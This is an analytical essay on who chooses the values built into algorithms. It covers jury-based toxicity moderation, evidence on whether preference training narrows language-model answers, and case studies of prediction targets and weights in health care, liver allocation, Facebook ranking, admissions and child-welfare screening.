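Developers usually combine raters' labels by majority vote and train a model on the result. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each individual rater would score a comment for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 4. The operator chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for instance six men and six women, divided equally among four racial groups. The program draws matching raters at random, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median of the averages. A comment counts as toxic if that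 median is 1 or more.

Replacing one juror can change the outcome. Suppose the model predicts that each juror from group A would give a comment a toxicity score of 0.6 and each juror from group B would give it 1.6. With eight jurors from A and four from B, the average is (8 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.6) ÷ 12 = 0.93, and the comment stays up. If a juror from B replaces one from A, the average rises to 1.02 and the comment counts as toxic. The program can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, so an operator can see how much the decision depends on who is on the jury.

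In a test on 5,000 comments, the jury learning model's predictions of individual raters' scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning how people differ within groups. Jury learning reduced the average error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.87 to 0.60 for white raters.

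The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the results. The share of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times their share in the ordinary training data, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. The juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to involve divisive comments, on which two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

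These numbers show that the choice of raters matters, and that some moderators will choose a more varied group if given the option. They don't show that the new decisions were better, or that a company would choose as the moderators did. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could exclude a relevant group or seat racist jurors, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid responsibility for its policies. They propose publishing the jury's composition so that others can challenge it, but the operator would still choose whose values to include.

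The simulated jurors also never discuss the case. A real juror can change the others' minds by explaining why a joke about stammering is cruel, but a simulated one only contributes a twelfth of the average, so deaf users who were given one seat could still lose every case.

### Whether training narrows the answers

Steering works only if a model can still express values that its makers did not favour. Gabriel warned that training methods may limit which values developers can build in later, and researchers have since tested several versions of that idea.

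Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after alignment training, which includes preference training. They measured how far each model's answers were from those of people in opinion surveys, on a scale where 0 means the two sets of answers are distributed identically. The distance grew after training in nearly all their comparisons. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) similarly reports that base models, which are trained on large amounts of text but have not had this later training, matched human behaviour better in almost every direct comparison. The gap grew across generations of Qwen, a Chinese family of models.

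*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measures variety directly by asking two versions of a Qwen model 200 questions ten times each. The base version averaged 9.26 distinct answers per question, and the trained version averaged 3.58. However, the questions came from a test of truthfulness, and a model that gives fewer different answers to factual questions may have improved.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found support for that more favourable reading in older models. The content that training removed was mostly unhelpful. Training made the model's answers more alike, which reduced one form of pluralism, but it increased another by making a single answer to a controversial question much more likely to present both sides.

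Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, criticise a widely discussed claim that models give strikingly uniform answers to open-ended requests. They found that much of the measured similarity arose because the answers responded to the same prompt, though some remained after they allowed for this. Preference training may not be the main cause of the similarity. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that answers were already strikingly similar after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from examples to follow instructions.

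Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of models' answers with people's preferences, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 models on the same everyday requests. For example, someone who writes about struggling with a loss might want religious comfort or secular advice. The models' English answers consistently leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences.

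In preference training, raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. Asking for four responses representing "diverse values" raised that to 60%. The models could evidently write such answers but rarely did so without being asked for diverse values. Making their choice of words more random did not reliably help.

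For someone whose needs are unusual, a narrow default is tolerable if a sentence of explanation can change it. There is evidence that training can also weaken a model's ability to adjust in this way. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models given examples, such as one person's opinions, could predict the next one. Instruction training made accuracy significantly worse in 35 of 76 comparisons and better in only seven. The paper's alternative, which trains a model on many varied answers to the same kind of task, usually matched the base models and sometimes beat them.

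In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, in everyday decisions. The models soon chose that side almost every time by default. With further training, they also became worse at following explicit instructions to take the other side, even on topics the training had not covered.

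Most of these failures seemed to occur because the models could no longer tell which answer matched the other side. They only occasionally identified it and then chose a different one. After a little training on identifying the matching answer, one model went from following almost none of the instructions to following more than 90%, while largely keeping its default. The two tasks had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery. Commercial models also learn from a much wider mixture of goals, so the experiment shows what one-sided training can do, but not how much of it any chatbot in use has had.

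Dierking and colleagues also propose letting developers set a target for how often each perspective appears, and penalising the model during training for departing from it. In early tests, this moved the answers closer to the target while the model still learned the behaviour that training rewarded. Someone still has to choose the target. A developer who matched it to the population would give small minorities very little space, and one who gave every view an equal share would have to decide what counts as a separate view.

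### Shared decisions, harmful views and private data

Letting each person choose an algorithm's values cannot resolve a decision that people share. If two patients need the same kidney and each can adjust the values of the program that allocates it, each has a reason to choose values that put them first. Letting each hospital set its own values would help only if the hospitals did not share donors.

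Pluralists can reply that the patients could accept a common rule that each would have found fair before falling ill, which is the sort of agreement Gabriel seeks. Parts of the decision may also be personal. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a doctor choosing between treatments could use a jury that reflects the patient's own preferences about quality of life. But pluralists still have to rely on a vote, an institution or a rule of priority to decide who gets the kidney.

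Most systems that score people do not let those people choose the values behind the score. A parent under investigation cannot choose the values built into a child-protection score, and a loan applicant cannot choose how the bank weighs their debts. Personalisation works best when the person who chooses the setting also bears most of the consequences. This is often true of chatbots, but much less often of systems that decide who gets money, work or care.

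Another objection is that personalisation can protect harmful views from challenge. A user could ask for a chatbot that treats an ethnic group with contempt, or one that encourages extreme dieting. A model may also protect a user's views without being asked. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models covered fewer perspectives once they had information about the user's beliefs. Someone who mentions a belief in passing may then hear fewer reasons against it, perhaps without realising that the answer has changed.

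Sorensen and colleagues accept in their 2024 roadmap that developers should rule out some settings, such as hate speech, and allow customisation within those limits. A developer could also have the model follow a user's values when giving personal advice but present several views on public questions. Both replies seem sensible, but both require someone to set a boundary for everyone. Whoever allows a religious view of marriage but not a racist one has made a choice that personal settings cannot replace.

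Personalisation also needs information that members of small groups may have good reasons to withhold. Gordon and colleagues note that a varied jury may depend on private facts such as sexual orientation, and that an attacker could combine the data with other records to identify people. The risk is greater for people with rare combinations of characteristics. The data included only 54 Hispanic conservative men, so adding one uncommon disability might leave a single person. Their program excludes groups with too few raters from the jury, which avoids some bad predictions but leaves the smallest groups unrepresented.

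One reply is to ask what people need instead of who they are. The crossing card needs to store only a green time of 30 seconds, without a diagnosis. A user can ask a chatbot to leave calorie counts out of its advice without giving a reason, so the developer doesn't need a database of people with eating disorders. This avoids much of the privacy problem, as long as the model still follows such requests.

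It also puts the work on people whom the default does not fit. They have to know that another setting exists and what to ask for, and perhaps ask again on every new service. Some people with an eating disorder hide it from their families or do not recognise it themselves. They are unlikely to change a chatbot's settings because of it, so the developer still has to choose a default for them.

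## Does the choice of target and weights decide who is served?

The question of who should choose a system's values matters only if the choice changes who gets help. Some engineers doubt that it has to, because they think a target can be technically correct. In their view, a hospital states what it wants, a data scientist finds the variable that measures it, and any unfairness comes from bad records or from how staff use the score. Their opponents think every target involves a value judgment, so even with perfect records someone would have to decide whose problem the system solves.

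This became a public dispute in 2020, after a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) describes this view as popular among AI researchers and argues against it.

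The value judgment in choosing a target could be unavoidable and still make little difference, for instance if every sensible target picked the same people or if staff ignored the score. To tell whether it matters, one has to find out what happens to people when the target changes.

### How sure is sure enough

Philosophers who think values are unavoidable often rely on *inductive risk*, the risk of error in any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

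Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* extends this argument to machine learning with the example of a program that detects human shapes. If the program turns on the lights in an office, 75% accuracy is inconvenient but acceptable, whereas it should be nearly perfect if it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. The same training images could serve both purposes, so they cannot determine how much error to tolerate.

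Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, makes a similar argument about software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Designers have to make trade-offs that reflect values, and the results may harm some groups more than others. Biddle also examines *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a case about a judge's use of such software in sentencing. The software was proprietary, so the defendant could not see how the company had made those trade-offs.

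The program in that case, COMPAS, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 COMPAS scores and found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Researchers then showed that several reasonable tests of fairness conflict when groups reoffend at different rates.

Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, compared with 20 of 100 in another. A program catches 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. So it flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. Among people who would not reoffend, the false alarm rate is 10 ÷ 50 = 20% in the first group and 4 ÷ 80 = 5% in the second. A designer who wants equal false alarm rates has to let the groups differ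 in either the share of reoffenders caught or the share of flags that are correct.

Johnson points out that both sides of the COMPAS debate argue from the harm that errors cause. Critics think a false alarm does more harm to people whom the justice system already treats worse. Defenders reply that judges without the software might be even more biased.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. COMPAS could fit this description, since it produces a score and the judge decides. Rudner had anticipated the objection and held that anyone who states a probability has already accepted that it is correct. Johnson allows that a computer might be an exception if it came close enough to ideal probabilistic reasoning. But most automated systems go on to classify people, so very few could qualify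 for this exception.

Jeffrey's answer also leaves open the choice of target, because someone must still decide which outcome the program assigns a probability to. If the program learned from arrests, its score depends partly on where the police patrol, much as a second referral to a child-welfare hotline depends on who is watching the family.

Johnson's other main argument, adapted from the philosopher Helen Longino, is that even standards that look purely scientific, such as simplicity, carry values. For example, researchers testing the sleeping pill Ambien ignored average differences in metabolism between men and women, and American regulators approved it in 1992 with one recommended dose for both. Twenty years later, research showed that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have, so many were unfit to drive the next morning. The case is a clear example of a majority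 norm, with men as the standard patient. It is weaker evidence against value-free science, because a researcher who cared only about the truth would also have wanted to know that women process the drug differently.

### A rule for a task

Stinson thinks much of the disagreement over whether algorithms are biased comes from the word "algorithm". The claim that they are biased is silly if the word means bare mathematics, and obviously true if it means software together with the institution that uses it. Stinson defends the claim for a meaning between these two, a set of rules for a particular task.

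Alphabetical order can disadvantage some ethnic groups when it decides who is served first. In 2020 Toronto-area school boards used it to assign pupils to online classes, then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. In American census data, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. The school boards' records were accurate, so LeCun's remedy of better data would not have prevented the delay.

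The weights inside a model can do similar harm. When the pandemic cancelled British school-leaving exams in 2020, officials used a model to adjust the grades teachers had given. Stinson objects to how heavily the model weighted each school's past results, but accepts the exam records and the decision to predict exam results. If no pupil at a weak school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, the model could not predict one even for a brilliant pupil there. The weighting did no harm to typical pupils at typical schools.

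These cases show that accurate data and a reasonable target can still lead to unfair results. They don't show that every target reflects a value judgment. The conference's use of alphabetical order suggests that some rules are harmless when nothing scarce is being allocated.

### Accurate costs and sicker patients

The health algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs is the best-documented test of whether the target matters. Hospitals used its scores to select people with complex illnesses for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. The industry estimates that tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to the software's inputs, target and scores, and to records of what later happened to the patients. Outside researchers seldom get all of this for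 a commercial product.

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

The software predicted costs about equally well for both races. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. An auditor who checked only costs would probably have approved the software. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

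This happened because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other causes, such as transport, inflexible jobs, mistrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudice. The software did not use race as an input. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because Black patients did cost less.

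To measure the gap, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A working system might not reach that figure, because the simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which nobody knows in advance.

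The label experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
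|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group that would get help first. That group then accounted for a smaller share of costs, down from 16.5% to 12.1%, but for about 40% more of the chronic conditions.

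*The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) argues that there can be no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, though companies and government agencies often claim there is, because accuracy is always relative to the chosen output variable. The table supports this, since whether the conditions model is less accurate depends on whether accuracy is measured against costs or illness. But anyone with a reason to keep one variable does face a trade-off. For example, an insurer that needs a budget forecast would get a worse one from the conditions model.

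### What doctors and the manufacturer could repair

Doctors were supposed to compensate for the software's mistakes, but they hardly did. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues report a p-value of 0.83 for the difference, which suggests it could easily be chance. If the hospital had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score, 26.9% would have been Black.

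The manufacturer achieved much more by changing the label. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new label cut the excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction, with the same inputs and training process and still without using race.

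That was a first step, and in 2019 the researchers still only hoped to see such improvements in a future version of the product. A US federal rule issued in 2024 required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find tools with inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital that checked the cost algorithm's inputs would have found age and sex but not race, so to notice the racial gap it would have had to check what the software was predicting.

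Someone who believes in technically correct targets can reply that this was an ordinary mistake. The hospital wanted to find people with complex health needs, cost was a bad measure of need, and a competent data scientist would have replaced it without needing an ethical argument. This is a strong reply, because the software's stated purpose was to predict health needs, and some targets are plainly worse than others for that purpose.

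But Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable because the programme was also meant to save money. Avoidable cost is a defensible compromise and gives a Black share of 21.0%, compared with 26.7% for chronic conditions. More data would not determine how the hospital should weigh savings against illness. A count of conditions is also biased, because records include a condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are.

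### Five years of benefit from a new liver

In Britain, a similar problem arose over how far into the future a score should predict. Until March 2018, the transplant centre nearest to the donor got the first offer of a liver and gave it to its sickest suitable patient. The public agency NHS Blood and Transplant then began offering livers from brain-dead donors to named patients across the country. According to the agency's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the new method should gain more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

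The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to a presentation by NHS Blood and Transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant defines it as a difference:

benefit = predicted five-year survival with this liver − predicted five-year survival on the waiting list.

Suppose two patients need the same liver. The invented figures below show how many years of life a transplant is expected to add for each patient.

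| Period counted | Patient aged 25 | Patient aged 65 | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next five years | 4.7 − 3.5 = 1.2 | 4.2 − 2.0 = 2.2 | The older patient |
| The rest of life | 40 − 6 = 34 | 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 | The younger patient |

Young people tend to survive longer without a transplant, so they have less to gain from one in the next five years. Most of their benefit would come later, and the score doesn't include it.

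PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, explains that the designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data. The organisations quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the score could predict more benefit for older patients who were not ill enough to join the waiting list than for many younger patients with severe disease. This could happen without anyone deciding that older people mattered more, because the five-year limit came from the available data. Friedman and Nissenbaum would call such a limit technical bias.

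The scheme also achieved some of its aims. It redirected livers from younger to older patients, which evened out death rates across ages, and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. Someone who thinks everybody's next five years matter equally could consider this an improvement on the old rule.

A score that counts only survival also leaves out suffering that doesn't kill. One patient told the organisations that constant itching from a liver disease made sleep almost impossible and ended any normal life. Because itching was the reason for the transplant, this patient was on a separate list for unusual cases and had to wait two years. Another, who was 27 when transplanted, had planned to commit suicide if life on the list got any worse. The organisations want quality of life to count, though they admit it is hard to compare across diseases.

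Officials have responded several times. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that the agency updated the score's estimates in October 2022 and stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital in May 2023. It also adjusted the score after finding an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. A full review followed, and in December 2025 Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that it was complete and would move to implementation. Ian Rowe, who co-authored the 2024 study, is jointly leading that work.

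The review accepted much of the criticism. PSC Support, a charity for people with a rare disease of the bile ducts, reports that the review linked these patients' longer waits to the scheme's weighting of age. The review recommended that a revised scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable, and that a needs-based score include quality of life.

Better data can therefore correct part of the problem. But even with a complete record of every patient's life, the agency would have to choose how many years ahead to count. If it counted whole lifetimes, most 65-year-olds would rank below most 25-year-olds, and the older patients could reasonably object that five more years are worth as much to them as to anyone else.

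### Five points for an angry face

Facebook's news feed shows what changing the weights can do when the target stays the same. The company ranked posts partly by predicting how users would react. In October 2021, the Washington Post reported from leaked internal documents that, starting in 2017, the formula counted an emoji reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, the same as five likes.

A simplified version of the formula multiplies each reaction's probability by its weight and adds the results. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post about a friend's wedding and a 1% chance of sending it a heart. The post scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15. A post with a false rumour has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of an angry face, so it scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.19 and appears first. If the angry face has a weight of zero, the rumour's score falls to 0.04.

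According to the Post, a Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could bring more spam and abuse. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight of the angry face in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity on the site did not fall.

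Facebook said in 2018 that it was changing the feed to encourage meaningful interactions between friends and family. When the Post published its story, a spokeswoman said the company was still trying to understand which content creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, so that it could show less of it.

This evidence comes from one company's internal research, which outsiders could not repeat. If it is right, a single weight changed what a very large number of people read, but it is less clear that the weight reflected anyone's values. Since activity didn't fall, the old weight seems to have gained the company little, and it may have been a bad guess about what users wanted. Stinson describes a similar case at YouTube, which optimised its recommendations for viewing time and clicks. Its designers may have thought engagement was a reasonable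 proxy for satisfaction.

### When a different score made no difference

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model's details may not matter. It reports a randomised experiment on 19,545 real applications at a selective American university in 2022. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. Each score came from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random.

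The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. If officers followed the scores, applicants should have been admitted more often when officers saw the higher one. The estimated increase was 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened.

The experiment rules out an effect larger than about one percentage point. The university admitted only 5.44% of applicants overall, and about 4% of those on whom the models disagreed, so one extra point would raise that second group's chance of admission by a quarter. The result therefore excludes a large effect on the number of people admitted, but not one that some applicants would care about.

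It also tests only a change in training data, which is narrower than a change of target. Both models predicted whether the university would have admitted the applicant in the past, and they differed only in which years of records they had learned from. Switching models would not have helped an applicant whom both underrated, perhaps because the university had rarely admitted anyone similar. Lee and colleagues state that their result does not show that either model was fair.

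The result shows that a score's influence depends on what people do with it. The university presented its scores as a rough signal for deciding which applications deserved attention, and never used them as a cut-off. Officers also read essays and recommendation letters. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers ignored the scores or discounted small differences between them.

Other field studies that Lee and colleagues review had mixed results. In one randomised experiment, giving American judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. In Virginia, higher scores did lead to longer sentences, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. In Kentucky, judges overrode the recommended default to set harsher bail terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, so their discretion made the disparity worse.

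The hospital's software had more direct influence than the university's because it automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile. The liver score determines which patient gets the offer, and no official reads Facebook posts before the formula ranks them. The target probably matters most in systems like these, where something is scarce and the score triggers the decision.

### How a trial could compare targets

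None of these studies randomly assigned different targets to a working system and followed what happened to people. A hospital could do this by randomly assigning patients to one of two rules for selecting who gets extra care, one based on predicted cost and the other on predicted illness. Both rules are defensible, so the hospital would not knowingly be giving anyone a worse one, at least until the results came in.

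If Black patients made up 14.1% of those selected by cost and 26.7% of those selected by illness, as in the label experiment, the hospital would need only about 160 selected patients under each rule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller groups require much larger trials. If people with a particular disability made up 1% of patients selected by cost and 2% of those selected by illness, the hospital would need about 2,300 under each rule. No trial would be large enough for someone with a unique combination of needs, so somebody would have to examine the case individually.

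The trial should also measure patients' health afterwards. Health systems that use such software assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care. If the sickest patients were too ill to benefit, a target based on illness would bring more of them into the programme but help fewer patients overall. In that case the best target might be how much the programme would improve each patient's health, which is harder to predict than cost or illness. The hospital would still have to decide whether improvement meant longer life, less pain or fewer emergencies.

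Before any trial, the hospital can run a much cheaper check. It can score last year's patients on every target that someone is willing to defend, then compare the lists of people who would have got help. If the lists are nearly identical, the hospital can safely leave the choice of target to its data scientists. If they differ, somebody has to look at the patients who appear on only one list and decide which of them should have got help.

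## Do designers' norms end up in the system?

Whoever chooses a system's target has power over other people if changing that target changes who gets help. Critics often conclude that automated systems reflect their makers' values, so that a team of healthy young engineers will build for healthy young people. But a team may also choose a target because the records already exist, a client will pay for it, or it is easy to predict. In that case, hiring different engineers would change little, since they would have the same records and client.

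### Four hundred engineers with the same task

An experiment can separate the influence of designers from that of their data by giving many people the same task and randomly varying the conditions. In 2020, Bo Cowgill and colleagues reported such an experiment with about 400 AI engineers, each of whom built a program to predict people's math performance. The researchers randomly varied whether each engineer received biased or better training data, and whether they also got a reminder about bias, technical advice or different incentives. They then tested the programs on about 20,000 people whose actual performance was known.

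Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions came mostly from biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked harder and responded more to incentives. The study found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so predictions improved when averaged across groups.

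This counts against the idea that a system's bias mirrors the prejudices of whoever codes it. It is weaker evidence about whether designers' values affect the choice of what to predict, because every engineer had to predict mathematics performance. That choice caused the harm in the health algorithm.

### From a good customer to a credit score

Passi and Barocas studied how people choose a target by observing them at work. One of the two worked for six months in 2017 on the data science team of a large American e-commerce and media company, and conducted more than 50 interviews. One of the company's subsidiaries collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, then sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying.

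Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the applicant's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they set out to predict which dealer would finance which applicant. But few dealers shared their decisions, and the data scientists said the task was impossible without those decisions.

The team turned to credit scores instead. It had these for only about 10% of applicants, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. Market research and business lore suggested that applicants above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team reduced the task to predicting whether a score was above or below 500. For people near that line, the model did barely better than chance. The team considered buying more data, couldn't tell in advance whether it would help, and decided against it. The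 company later halted the project.

Each version would have served different borrowers. Matching applicants to dealers would have given most people some chance of a loan, but it would have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudice. A cut-off at 500 would have hidden everyone below it, even from dealers who had lent to such people before, but it might have introduced dealers to applicants they used to overlook. The team did not explicitly debate these effects as ethical questions. Passi and Barocas conclude that business needs, available data, the choice of proxy and the type of task affected the target much more than the practitioners' own values did.

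The project still had a norm built into it. Everyone assumed that a good applicant was one who was good for the dealer, regardless of whether the loan would be good for the borrower. That assumption came from how the company made money, so an engineer with different politics would have inherited it too.

### Where validity gives way

The 15 data scientists interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* described similar compromises. Besides validity, they wanted a target that a model could predict well, that they could explain simply, that didn't cost too much to collect or maintain, and that would work in other schools or hospitals. They were often more flexible about validity than about predictive performance. One abandoned any project whose AUC was below 0.7. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person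 without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers suspect that such rigid limits are common because performance comes as a single number, while validity needs several kinds of evidence.

One participant wanted to predict the complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. It proved hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney function, which was easier because it was closely related to the blood measurements already in the data. The purpose was to demonstrate a new method, and the participant would have been stricter in a clinic.

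Several participants copied a definition from an earlier project, which can carry one team's norm into another team's system without anyone choosing it again. The head of a team that built an essay-scoring program adopted the field's most popular measure of success and found that the resulting model never gave the top mark of six. Some students submitted 30 to 60 attempts trying to get a six.

Sometimes a data scientist's own idea of merit did enter the system directly. One participant measured students' "academic work ethic" by predicting their grades from their test scores and treating lower-than-predicted grades as a sign of poor work ethic. The measure correlated with whether students later stayed at college and graduated, but it would presumably also give a poor score to a clever student who missed months of school through illness. Another participant refused to set extra tests that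 would have improved the data, because they would take time from lessons.

These are self-reports from people the researchers recruited through their professional networks. But together with Passi and Barocas's fieldwork, they give a fairly consistent picture, in which data and cost determine which targets a team can consider, and personal norms have some influence on the choice among those targets.

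### How Allegheny County chose what to predict

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports about children to investigate. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, but staff can decide whether to investigate other reports, such as those about truancy, milder neglect or a parent's drug use. The tool's makers explained their decisions in unusual detail in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the county Department of Human Services' collection of technical reports, evaluations and answers to common questions.

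Rhema Vaithianathan, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, who designed the tool, wanted to identify children at risk of future abuse, neglect or death. In about five years, only 21 children had died or suffered a near-fatal injury more than 50 days after an earlier call, too few to train a model. The designers couldn't use confirmed neglect because the county had no meaningful definition of it for most reports. Two outcomes had enough records: another referral within two years, for children whose reports had been dismissed, and placement in foster care within two years, for children whose cases had been investigated.

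The tool's first version predicted both re-referral and foster placement. Since late 2018 it has predicted only foster placement. The county dropped re-referral partly because it had a weaker link to serious abuse and partly because Black children are most overrepresented at the referral stage.

A foster placement is a decision by the authorities, so critics ask whether the tool merely predicts what the child welfare system will do. The county replies that a judge orders each placement and that lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county, which makes the outcome reasonably independent of county staff. But a judge can rule only on families whose cases reach the court. The county has better evidence from hospital records. Among children with the highest score, 0.65% had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest. The score is therefore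 associated with real harm, though it may not reflect harm equally well for every kind of family.

The table lists the makers' or the county's stated reasons for seven design choices.

| Design choice | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Predict long-term risk instead of immediate danger | Similar scores in healthcare help clinicians look beyond the present crisis |
| Predict foster placement | Deaths were too rare, and confirmed neglect had no meaningful definition |
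| Leave out race | It did not substantially improve accuracy |
| Drop public benefit records in 2018 | New data no longer matched the older records |
| Drop most behavioural health records in 2018 | The data had changed too much over time |
| Add the current allegation in 2018 | Hotline staff asked for it and had more confidence in the score with it |
| Use a simple formula | It combined good accuracy with ease of checking |

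Convenience and the available data explain most of these choices. The clearest norm the designers deliberately built in is the focus on long-term risk. Hotline staff were used to judging the current allegation, and the designers wanted them to consider the child's history as well, so they left the allegation out of the score. They added it when staff asked, and the final formula contains some of the staff's norms as well as the designers'.

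The designers began with more than 800 variables and dropped any with a *t-ratio*, the estimated effect divided by the uncertainty of the estimate, below 1.6. They then repeated the analysis on 50 random samples and kept variables above 2.2, which left 112. A footnote describes the first cut-off as "rather arbitrary", and another describes the second as based on trial and error. The usual standard for statistical significance is about 1.96, so the first cut-off was more lenient than usual and the second was stricter. The designers used both cut-offs in the first version and selected variables by a different method in the second version.

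*The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union's audit of the tool, treats such thresholds as policy decisions because they could determine whether a parent's diagnosis or benefit history counts against a family. The audit is right about the effects, but the footnotes are weak evidence of the designers' values, since they suggest that the designers had no particular result in mind. An arbitrary choice can harm a family as much as a deliberate one without expressing anybody's values.

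### One score for a whole household

The model estimates a probability for each child and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers about 5% of the children in the test data. Hotline staff see only the highest score in the household, or a label based on it. Under the rules in Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a household is high risk if that score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16. The software then selects an investigation by default, but a supervisor can override this.

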